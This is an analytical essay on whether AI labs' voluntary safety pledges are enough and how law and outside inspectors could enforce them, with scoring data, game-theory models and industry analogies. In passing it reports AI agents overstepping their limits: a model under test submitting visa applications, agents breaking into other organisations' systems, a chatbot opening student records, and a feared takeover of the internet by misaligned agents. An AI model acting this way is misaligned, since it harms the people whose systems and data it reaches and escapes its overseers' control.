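The companies' earlier pledges mostly covered activities such as testing and publishing. This time they promised a chain of people who check one another's work, which is an improvement. The rule on hacking was also topical after the break-ins of 2026.

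The Accord has no legal force, although Trump called it morally binding. It also leaves the companies a lot of room in how they comply. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it neither sets up a common auditor nor specifies a single testing method. One company could therefore give its auditor six months with its engineers while another gave its auditor a week with some documents, and both would have kept their promises. "Independent" is also a loose term for a board committee. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so any director on its committee depends on him for the seat. OpenAI's existing safety committee belongs to the nonprofit's board rather than the company's, so it isn't clear whether it counts.

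Two weeks before the signing, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). She wanted standards for measurement, a way to tell people outside the company about failed checks, and a duty to fix what the testers find. The signatories of the Accord agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and accepted a duty to fix problems, though each company enforces that duty on itself. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, but the four layers include no duty to tell anyone else.

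### What has happened since the signing

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) traced the group's first "action" to an Anthropic incident. A State Department spokesman said that a model under test had submitted visa applications in that incident.

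The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. It has 120 days to work out how the government should handle the rapid development of AI, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. If the count began on the day of the meeting, it would end on 12 February 2027. The task force asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. It also told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

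None of this put the Accord itself into practice. On 2 December VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, described the state of AI oversight as "no new laws, no real enforcement". The next day, members of the task force met the signatories, and the White House announced the first dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
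- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum standards for those controls.
- Also by 31 January, each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

The first of these will be easy for outsiders to check if the companies name their auditors. The minimum standards will be harder to judge, since the companies are to develop them themselves. The board meeting is only an aim, so a company that missed the date would not strictly have broken its word.

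### Scoring the promises of 2023

Wang and colleagues ran the first comprehensive check on how well the signatories had kept the White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 items, each taken word for word from the original text, and scored all 16 companies on every item, making 480 judgments in total. A company got one point if its own public documents, available by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the item required, and zero otherwise. The researchers used no evidence from journalists, leaks or outside tests.

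OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. The average was 53%. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%.

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Identify AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Companies that made neither got full marks; the other eight averaged 84% |
| Publish reports on models | 64% | All 16 described what their models could do |
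| Research risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their safety teams |
| Share information on risks | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum; only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government |
| Attack their own models | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for covering all the listed dangers |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | None got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
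| Reward outsiders for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | Ten or eleven companies scored zero |

The two figures for model weights come from an inconsistency in the paper. Wang and colleagues give an average of 17% in the abstract, with 11 companies scoring zero, but their table of scores gives an average of 23%, with ten scoring zero. The difference is due entirely to Palantir, a data-analysis company that they list among the zeros in the text but give full marks in the table. Changing one of 16 scores from 0% to 100% raises the average by 6.25 points, which accounts for the gap. The commitment ranks last on either figure.

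A low mark for protecting model weights does not necessarily mean that a company protects them poorly, because companies have good reasons not to describe their security in public. The researchers accept that full openness about security could weaken it, but they point out that for every item under this commitment, at least one company met it publicly, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

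### How one sentence can change a score

Anthropic's zero for restricting access to weights shows how much the method depends on what companies write. In the 2023 text, signatories agree to limit access to model weights to people whose jobs require it. Wang and colleagues found that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy discussed tools for managing access but did not specifically say that Anthropic restricted access to the weights, so they gave no point.

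It would be surprising if Anthropic let any employee copy its most valuable asset. The company got the other two points under this commitment, for its cybersecurity practices and its insider-threat programme. Adding one sentence to its policy would have raised its total from 24 points to 25, level with OpenAI, without any change to its security. A company that published the same sentence and then ignored it would also have got the point.

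The rubric is generous in other places. Anthropic makes no audio or image models, so it automatically received all four points for identifying AI-generated sound and images. Without those four items, it would have 20 points out of 26, or 77%. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organizations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. The researchers decided to credit helpful steps even when a company's other actions contradicted those steps.

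Wang and colleagues rejected some of the companies' own claims. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information because it had published material about its models. Wang and colleagues already counted that as public reporting and wanted evidence of something beyond it, so Meta got no point. Salesforce also got no point, because it cited its rewards for finding security flaws but didn't say whether they covered its AI systems.

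Two researchers scored all 480 items separately and agreed on 363 (76%), though two people tossing coins would agree on about half. All of the researchers then discussed the other 117 items and settled on a score for each. They attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. For example, one item requires companies to "advance privacy", but nobody has defined how much progress is enough.

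We also can't tell from the scores whether the pledge changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the group that joined two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories already worked in ways that fitted the commitments. To measure the effect of signing, they would have needed scores from before July 2023, or from similar companies that never signed.

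The scores are an even weaker guide to whether a company is safe, because a point for testing shows only that the company tested, and its tests may not have been good enough. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only two credited with testing for every danger in the 2023 text, including what models do when they can use tools. In 2026 both companies' models used tools to break into other organizations' systems. This doesn't show that the scores were wrong, since lower-scoring companies' models might have been too weak to break into anything.

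### Grades for safety, and a count of frameworks

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index that tries to judge quality as well as disclosure. For the December 2025 edition, outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got grades in the D range. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

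OpenAI could therefore rank first in one assessment, with 83%, and get a mediocre grade in another. Wang and colleagues looked for published evidence that OpenAI had kept its promises, while the institute's experts judged whether what it did was good enough. The experts' question is closer to what the public wants to know, but the answer depends much more on the judges' opinions. The institute also chose the questions, and it would like the companies to slow down. Its low grades for control are still fairly convincing, because the labs admit that they don't yet know how to control such systems.

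The obvious test of the Seoul commitments is whether each company published a framework. The nonprofit METR counted 12 companies that had done so by December 2025, including 10 of the 16 that signed in Seoul. The six signatories missing from its count were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Inflection had largely stopped trying to build the most advanced models by then, so its absence matters less than Zhipu's or Mistral's.

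Having a framework by the end of 2025 also doesn't mean that a lab finished it on time. xAI published only a draft for the Paris summit and said it would finish the document within three months, but took about six.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI separately made an unusually specific promise to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to "superalignment", research on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It gave itself four years and put Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, and Jan Leike in charge.

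Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his researchers had been struggling to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had turned down requests for much smaller amounts.

Even as written, the promise was smaller than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and labs' computing power grows very fast. If OpenAI's had grown tenfold by the end of the four years, the promised amount would have been only 2% of the new total. The failure is harder to excuse because keeping the promise would have taken a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power each year.

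OpenAI could in theory still say that it has until July 2027 and that other safety teams are using the computing power. It has never published how much computing power it had secured or how much of it has gone to this research, so nobody outside the company could confirm that. The public learned that the promise was in trouble only because people who knew about it talked.

### Safety reports that came late or not at all

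The companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 promised to publish reports on their important new models, including safety test results. In February 2025 OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes up what it finds, and published the safety report about three weeks later. Google was also about three weeks late with its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring, and said the first release had been experimental. A group of 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. xAI, which had signed in Seoul but not at the White House, released Grok 4 in July 2025 and took six weeks to publish a report.

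The White House text requires a report but sets no deadline, so a late report can still satisfy it. Wang and colleagues would also give a late report the same point as a punctual one, as long as it appeared before they stopped collecting evidence. But a late report is far less useful, because if it reveals a serious weakness three weeks after the model's release, anyone who wanted to exploit that weakness has had three weeks to do it.

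OpenAI defended the lack of a safety report for GPT-4.1 by saying that the model was not at the frontier. In July 2023 the companies had limited their commitments to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier" and named GPT-4 as an example of that frontier. Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on what "current" means. If it means July 2023, GPT-4.1 was probably covered, because it was better than GPT-4. If it means the day of release, GPT-4.1 was exempt, because OpenAI already sold stronger models. The second reading would be a very odd rule, since a lab in second place could keep releasing powerful models without ever reporting on them. The wording for the companies that joined in September 2023 is better, because it compares a new model with the company's own best.

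### Which promises the labs kept

The White House scores partly support the idea that companies keep promises that are easy to keep, visible and good for business. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since such descriptions also advertise the models. All 16 also got the point for joining a forum for sharing information, simply because they belonged to a government consortium. Fifteen published a list of uses they considered inappropriate, which helps a company defend itself if a customer does serious harm with its model.

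Commercial self-interest doesn't explain all the results. Rewarding people who find flaws costs little and brings good publicity, yet half of the companies scored zero for it. Protecting model weights is among the most commercially useful safeguards, but it scored lowest. The most likely explanation is that companies protect their weights but don't disclose how. If so, the scores reflect which promises companies like to talk about much more than which ones they keep.

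The individual cases are more revealing because their outcomes don't depend on a rubric. There are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a promise is most at risk when it competes with a release for chips or time. Computing power for superalignment would have come out of the supply OpenAI needed for its next models. Publishing a safety report on time can delay a launch while staff finish writing it, whereas joining a forum takes nothing away from the next product.

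If so, all six signatories of the Accord will probably have hired auditors by the new year, because auditors are affordable and not having one would be embarrassing. A much better test will come when an auditor finds a fault a week before a launch and says it will take two months to fix.

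## The argument that self-governance is not enough

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were two of the four OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. Six months later they wrote in The Economist that AI companies should not govern themselves. They had hoped OpenAI's unusual structure would make self-governance work, but had come to believe that it could not reliably withstand the pressure to make a profit. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, replied in the same magazine that an outside law firm had found that concerns about product safety did not prompt the decision. That makes Toner and McCauley's account weaker evidence of any particular safety failure. But the board could not make the dismissal last, which supports their broader claim whatever the reasons for firing Altman.

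The full argument for external oversight has five premises:

1. Safety costs a lab speed and money, while much of the harm from a failure falls on other people.
2. A lab that holds back alone may lose to one that doesn't.
3. Outsiders can't verify what a lab reports about itself.
4. The author of a rule can change it when it starts to bite.
5. One lab outside a pledge may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

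If all five are true, a lab's own rules are least reliable when the public most needs them. Anyone who wants external oversight still has to argue that outside bodies would fail less badly than the labs. Officials can be slow or ignorant, and the Pentagon spent much of 2026 trying to remove safeguards.

### Premise 1: much of the harm falls on others

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has made this argument for years. In Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety*, he and Blair Levin predicted in 2024 that without enforceable standards some companies would cut corners for profit and leave the rest of society to bear the consequences of unsafe products. He returned to the question of how to make labs decide in the public interest in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*. Anthropic itself repeatedly warned investors,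 before its shares began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026, that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

The best objection is that a company worth a trillion dollars has a great deal to lose. At OpenAI's reported valuation of $1.25 trillion, a month's delay that cut the chance of a company-ending disaster by one percentage point would be worth $12.5 billion to shareholders, which could easily exceed the lost profit. Investors may not even mind delays. Anthropic's shares rose 5% on the day its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that he had postponed the next model by at least six weeks, though one day's move after a volatile first week of trading is weak evidence.

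However, shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. A disaster that does $1.25 trillion of damage and one that does $50 trillion would cost them the same, so their incentive to prevent harm stops growing just as the harm becomes catastrophic. The company is also worth that much partly because investors expect it to remain among the leading labs, so shareholders have reason to fear delay as well as disaster. And the victims of an engineered epidemic would struggle to prove in court which company's model had helped create it.

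### Premise 2: the race as a two-lab game

Suppose two labs each decide whether to race or to hold back and take as long as their safety work requires. The scores below are invented, and a higher score is better for the lab.

| | Lab B holds back | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| Lab A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If lab B holds back, lab A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing gains A one point whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it can lead two labs to race even when their leaders sincerely want to be careful.

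A penalty removes the incentive to race once the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the one-point gain from racing. If the chance is 25%, the penalty must exceed 4, which is all a lab gets in its best outcome. If inspectors raise the chance to 80%, a penalty just above 1.25 is enough. A lab that breaks a voluntary pledge usually has a low chance of getting caught and faces no penalty except embarrassment.

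Suppose racing alone earns 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because customers distrust the reckless lab or because rushing is likely to cause an accident that hurts it too. A now does better by holding back if B holds back, earning 3 rather than 2.5, but still does better by racing if B races. Mutual restraint is therefore stable only if each lab trusts the other. If A thinks B will hold back with probability q, it expects 1 + 2q from holding back and 2 + 0.5q from racing, so it should hold back only when q is above two-thirds.

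Labs find it harder to trust each other when there are more of them. Suppose a single lab that races defeats the restraint of all the others, and a lab with five rivals is 90% sure, independently, that each will hold back. It can be only 59% sure that all five will, so it races. A modest expected penalty for racing, of 0.5, would lower the trust needed in the two-lab game from two-thirds to one-third. In this version, the law works mainly by reassuring labs that already want to hold back.

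Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) while working with OpenAI. The paper doesn't assume that labs must be in a prisoner's dilemma. It lists five things that make cooperation more likely. Four of them change a number in the table: a higher reward for joint restraint, a smaller loss for a lab that holds back alone, a smaller gain from racing alone, and a lower payoff from a mutual race. The fifth is greater confidence that the others will cooperate. Under this approach, companies and governments can partly choose which game labs are in.

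The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that a six-week delay is "very substantial" when leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. It adds that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post finding that OpenAI and Anthropic also kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slowdown. This looks like the first game. But a lab that cared only about the scores in the first table would not have accepted Anthropic's delay, so Anthropic must either value safety more or expect others to follow.

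One good objection to the premise is that labs compete repeatedly, so they can punish each other without a regulator. Suppose each of two labs holds back until it sees the other racing, then races in every later round. A lab that breaks the truce gets 4 now and 2 in each later round, while one that keeps it gets 3 every time. If each round is followed by another with probability d, keeping the truce is at least as good as breaking it when 3/(1 − d) ≥ 4 + 2d/(1 − d), which simplifies to d ≥ 1/2. So the truce can hold if there is at least an even chance of another round.

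But this works only if labs can see each other cheating. If cheating takes one extra round to discover, d has to be at least 0.71. Labs also have to expect later rounds. A lab that thinks the first company to automate AI research will gain a permanent lead may treat the next round as the last, and then no future punishment can deter it.

The other objection comes from Amodei, who believes in a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in a practice after a few candidates mention it. If competition for staff rewards caution, a lab that holds back alone loses less than premise 2 implies.

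This probably does happen, but mainly with practices that are easy to copy, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. Amodei accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real" and that Anthropic is best able to raise other labs' standards when it leads, which also speeds up the field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore pushes its rivals to run both races at once, which is a bad deal if its own safety standards are too low. In September, Amodei noted that some useful kinds of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Competition law may be an obstacle, so labs may need the government's help even to keep an agreement they all want.

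### Premise 3: outsiders can't check

In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (August, 2026), the AI auditor Anna August describes reviewing a university chatbot that was supposed to answer questions about the academic calendar but had started opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed the fault when they noticed it, but nobody had to record it, and August learned of it only because the university had invited her in. She thinks outsiders generally depend on the builders' goodwill to learn about an AI system's failures.

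David Duvenaud, who used to lead an alignment evaluation team at Anthropic, said that OpenAI had not disclosed all of its loss-of-control incidents and that companies should not be "grading their own homework" on catastrophic risks (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*). In November, OpenAI published perplexity figures in an effort to create a shared measure of progress, but they come from its own internal code and outsiders cannot verify them, according to InfoCom, citing TechCrunch.

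However, labs have published a good deal of information that makes them look bad. OpenAI let two outside organizations examine the Hugging Face break-in, and thezvi finds that the risk reports from Anthropic and OpenAI often contain embarrassing or alarming facts. A company determined to deceive the public would be unlikely to publish such facts.

The public shouldn't have to rely on companies choosing to be candid. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. But if an agent misbehaves entirely inside a lab, no outside victim can report it. By late September OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents, according to August, and outsiders will see only those the companies choose to disclose.

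Requiring risk reports by law would not be enough, because someone independent must also be able to check what the reports are based on. Thezvi doubts anyone could specify a report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game if they wanted to, and points out that Anthropic already wrote one framework to satisfy California's law in addition to its own Responsible Scaling Policy.

### Premise 4: the author can change the rule

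Tech Policy Press' *How to Avoid Repeating the Self Regulatory Fallacy with AI* predicts that companies will break voluntary AI pledges because private companies have ignored their own written rules for decades. Companies can also change a rule instead of breaking it. OpenAI deleted its ban on military uses in 2024, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in 2026.

The case for letting companies revise their own rules is that AI changes too fast for anyone else to keep up. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the giant in The Lord of the Rings who needs a day to say hello. He notes that in four years AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Thresholds fixed in a statute could soon be out of date. Companies also sometimes tighten their rules, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face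 attack.

This is a good reason to make rules easy to revise, but not to let the company decide when to revise them. A lab that changes a threshold two years before any model approaches it is probably correcting a mistake. If it changes the threshold in the week before a launch, outsiders can't tell whether it is correcting a mistake or making an excuse, and its own managers may not be able to either. A regulator can also update technical standards without a new statute, and it has no product to launch. It may still yield to lobbying, so the public gains most if the regulator has to explain its changes openly.

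### Premise 5: one lab may be enough

Amodei welcomed the White House Accord but argued that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). VandeHei and Allen quote his conclusion: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

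One objection is that a pledge can reduce the danger a lot even if it doesn't bind every lab. Suppose there are six labs, and each independently has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period if it is careless and a 1% chance if it keeps a strict pledge.

| Who is careful | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 47% |
| Five of the six | 14% |
| All six | 6% |

On these invented numbers, the pledge removes most of the risk even though one lab ignores it, so it is a mistake to dismiss an agreement just because some labs don't follow it. But once five labs are careful, the sixth causes most of the remaining risk, and the five can do little to reduce that risk by becoming more careful themselves. Bringing in the sixth lab cuts the remaining risk by more than half.

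A harder objection is that national law has limited reach too, since an American statute doesn't bind a lab in China or someone running a downloaded model. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that the best open-weight models are only about four months behind the leading closed American ones. Many of these open-weight models come from China, and anyone can strip out their refusals. Amodei reportedly puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months. On either figure, a strict law in one country would provide protection for only a limited time.

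So premise 5 counts against relying on national law alone, as well as against relying on pledges. But a national law still applies to every lab in the country, including those that would never sign a pledge. It could also make an international agreement easier, because a government can hardly ask China to accept limits that it doesn't impose on its own companies. In the meantime, careful labs may build defences. Amodei expects well-made AI to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly.

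### Chemical makers and nuclear operators

Other dangerous industries have tried to govern themselves. In 1984 a toxic gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical makers, afraid of losing the public's trust, launched a programme called Responsible Care at the end of the decade. Their trade association required its members to adopt codes on pollution, safety and transport, but didn't punish those that failed to meet them.

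Andrew King and Michael Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared the toxic emissions of chemical companies in the programme with those of chemical companies outside it. It found no evidence that joining made a company improve faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly. One likely reason is that a poor performer can join for the reputation and then do little, because nobody will expel it. King and Lenox could make this comparison only because federal law required plants to report their emissions, and no comparable public record exists for AI labs.

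However, emissions are a poor stand-in for catastrophes. In a 2013 study of accidents, Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran found that the programme had reduced them by roughly two-thirds. In a companion study, they found that participating plants polluted more than comparable plants outside the programme. An accident can kill a company's workers and wreck its equipment, whereas much of the damage from pollution falls on the neighbours. If both results are right, voluntary rules worked where the company itself would have suffered much of the harm from a failure. That fits premise 1 closely and gives some hope for the AI accidents that would hurt the lab responsible.

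American nuclear operators governed themselves better through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO sends teams of experienced staff to inspect and grade each plant. Chief executives hear how their plants compare, which embarrasses the laggards in front of their peers. Bad grades can also raise a plant's insurance costs. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), credits INPO with a large part in making American plants safer.

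INPO also had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission behind it. The case of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests how much that mattered, because the company took INPO's criticism seriously only after the commission shut the plant down. INPO had criticized the plant's management for years without getting much change. In March 1987 the commission ordered the shutdown after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then delivered a scathing judgment on the company's leadership, and top executives left.

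The comparison probably makes AI self-governance look more promising than it is, because nuclear utilities had an easier task. Most were regional monopolies, so they lost no customers by sharing safety lessons with each other. In the game above, their gain from racing alone was close to zero. The basic design of their reactors also changed slowly. AI labs, like the utilities, fear that an accident at one company will turn the public against all of them, but they compete for the same customers and staff. If nuclear utilities needed a regulator to back up their self-governance, AI labs almost certainly do too.

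### The labs' own calls for law

By the end of 2026 the heads of the leading labs were making large parts of this argument themselves. Amodei wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted by thezvi). On 30 November Amodei, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published calls for limits. Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis endorsed a British proposal for a global pact to keep humans in control, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, said there was "no path forward without regulation", VandeHei and Allen reported.

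| | Amodei, September | Amodei, 30 November | Altman and Brockman, 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main request | Slow the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work can keep up | A federal law with five elements | Limits on how far AI may surpass people, and proof of safeguards at each threshold |
| Who would enforce it | Outside evaluators at first; governments for wider coordination | Government, with power to block training or use | Left open |
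| What the company had done alone | Committed to embedded evaluators | Delayed a model and planned a 14-day wait before new models help build others | Paused work in September and published its perplexity figures |

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because models were helping to build their successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would meet even OpenAI's high bar for severe harm. He had seen little point in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about such dangers from them.

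His November essay calls for five legal requirements, which InfoCom and Common Dreams describe:

- Labs would assess the risks before training or internally using an advanced model, as well as before releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company.
- A powerful new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build its successors.
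- Labs could not go beyond set levels of ability unless their safeguards had improved to match.

Amodei wants states to remain free to go further than the federal law. He also wants companies to remain open to lawsuits even when they comply with it.

The waiting period illustrates premise 2. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days voluntarily, but Amodei would accept 60 to 90 days if the law imposed them on everyone. The difference need not be hypocrisy, since a lab in the first game above would do the same. It loses by holding back alone but does better if a penalty stops every lab, itself included, from racing.

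Altman and Brockman asked for less in their essay, where they want labs to establish common standards but don't ask Congress for a law. Altman had gone further in September, when he called for a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Sam Altman Warns AI Could 'Lose Control' or Concentrate Power*. OpenAI may still favour legislation, but standards with no named enforcer have the weaknesses described in premises 3 to 5.

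The political scientist Dave Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but doesn't want him to write the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that every item in the September plan benefits Anthropic, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. He compares monitoring without government backing to the relationship between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved accounts that hid enormous losses.

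### The fear of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets the rules or the regulator to serve its own interests. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, calls Amodei's plan an obvious case. VandeHei and Allen report his argument that big labs can afford the fixed costs of compliance but the many businesses making small custom models cannot. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) adds that large firms can influence common standards more easily than new competitors can.

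A fixed compliance cost burdens small companies more than large ones. If audits and paperwork cost $30 million a year, a lab with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.06% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue couldn't cover the cost from its revenue.

Suspicion of the labs' motives isn't limited to opponents of regulation. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many of the safety worries were genuine but warned against letting companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, found the timing of the calls for pacing very suspicious because cheap Chinese models were undercutting the American labs. In 2024, Toner and McCauley had urged lawmakers to keep their distance from the leading companies and suggested that Altman's calls for regulation might be self-serving.

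This is a strong argument about how to write a law, but it doesn't refute any of the five premises. A lab can benefit from a rule that the public also needs. Lawmakers could exempt small developers, which would answer most of Sacks's complaint, but safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that people can download and alter. A generous exemption protects start-ups but may also exempt the lab that causes a catastrophe. Lawmakers could reduce this conflict by basing the exemption on what a model can do rather than on the size of the company, though they would need a reliable way to measure capability.

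The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, prefers to punish people who use AI to break the law. *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) also supports national transparency rules and protection against catastrophic cyber risks, so the firm doesn't reject all rules for developers. Punishing users makes sense for fraud, but it does much less to protect against an engineered epidemic, whose creator may be dead or indifferent to prison, or a model that escapes without any criminal's involvement.

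Companies can also capture a law by making it too weak. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI says Anthropic has supported exactly one federal bill. According to Common Dreams, this was an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and stopped the government from blocking dangerous models unless they posed imminent catastrophic harm. The word "imminent" would weaken such a law much as it weakened OpenAI's old rule on warning the police. Bullock agrees with much of Amodei's essay but wants to judge Anthropic by what it lobbies for. This is a fair test, and it can soon be applied to Anthropic's lobbying of the new Congress.

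### Regulators who know too little

Labs employ most of the people who understand the newest models. In *Former FCC Chair Tom Wheeler on AI Regulation*, an interview with Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2024), Wheeler conceded that existing American agencies lack the culture, structure and staff to regulate AI, and concluded that the country would probably need a new agency.

Others conclude that self-governance is the best available option. City Journal calls it the path with the best prospect of sensible measures. CEPA's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI* favours a self-regulatory model because it expected Republicans and industry lobbyists to block a powerful regulator. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, but Trump can still veto what they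 pass. A voluntary scheme may therefore be all that the country can get for two years. That is a reason to make it as good as possible, but it is not evidence that it will work.

The labs' advantage in knowledge is also smaller than it looks. They know far more than officials about how they trained a model, but they admit that they often can't tell whether it has crossed a dangerous threshold. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI's development, think neither scientists nor regulators can reliably judge a model's future dangers. They warn that approving models case by case would let companies continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval", Common Dreams reports. If they are right, neither a better-staffed agency nor a lab's own experts would be enough.

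A well-informed regulator might also abuse its power. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* warns that a president who could shut down models would use that power against companies or model answers he disliked. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this a realistic worry. Cato wants a clear, objective definition of catastrophic risk and a judge to hear any attempt at a shutdown. Requiring a judge is a good idea, and an emergency procedure could let the government stop a model for a few days while the court considers the case. A completely objective definition is harder because the government would have to act on a forecast of harm, which requires judgment.

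### Critics who want more than pacing

Some critics think even Amodei's law would be much too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, said that nothing in it would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically and that the waiting periods were too short. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Common Dreams, it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulation is in place.

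Amodei rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they couldn't. That promise is itself a form of self-governance, so all five premises apply to it. Anthropic would have to notice that it was wrong, admit it with a trillion dollars at stake, and stop while its rivals continued.

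Thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company. If he would, his disagreement with Sanders and Casar is mostly about China and whether anyone could verify a treaty. If he would still refuse, they disagree about whether people can build the AI systems covered by the pause safely at all, and a better-designed regulator would not settle that.

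## How law and outside inspectors can make promises binding

A lab's promise becomes binding once somebody outside the lab can penalize it for breaking that promise. Officials have four main ways of doing this. They can sue a company whose public claims about safety are false, or require it to publish a safety framework and then follow it. They can also impose duties that apply whatever the company has promised, or have inspectors look inside the company. The first three methods depend on inspection more than they seem to, because officials cannot punish a breach they don't know about.

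### False claims about safety

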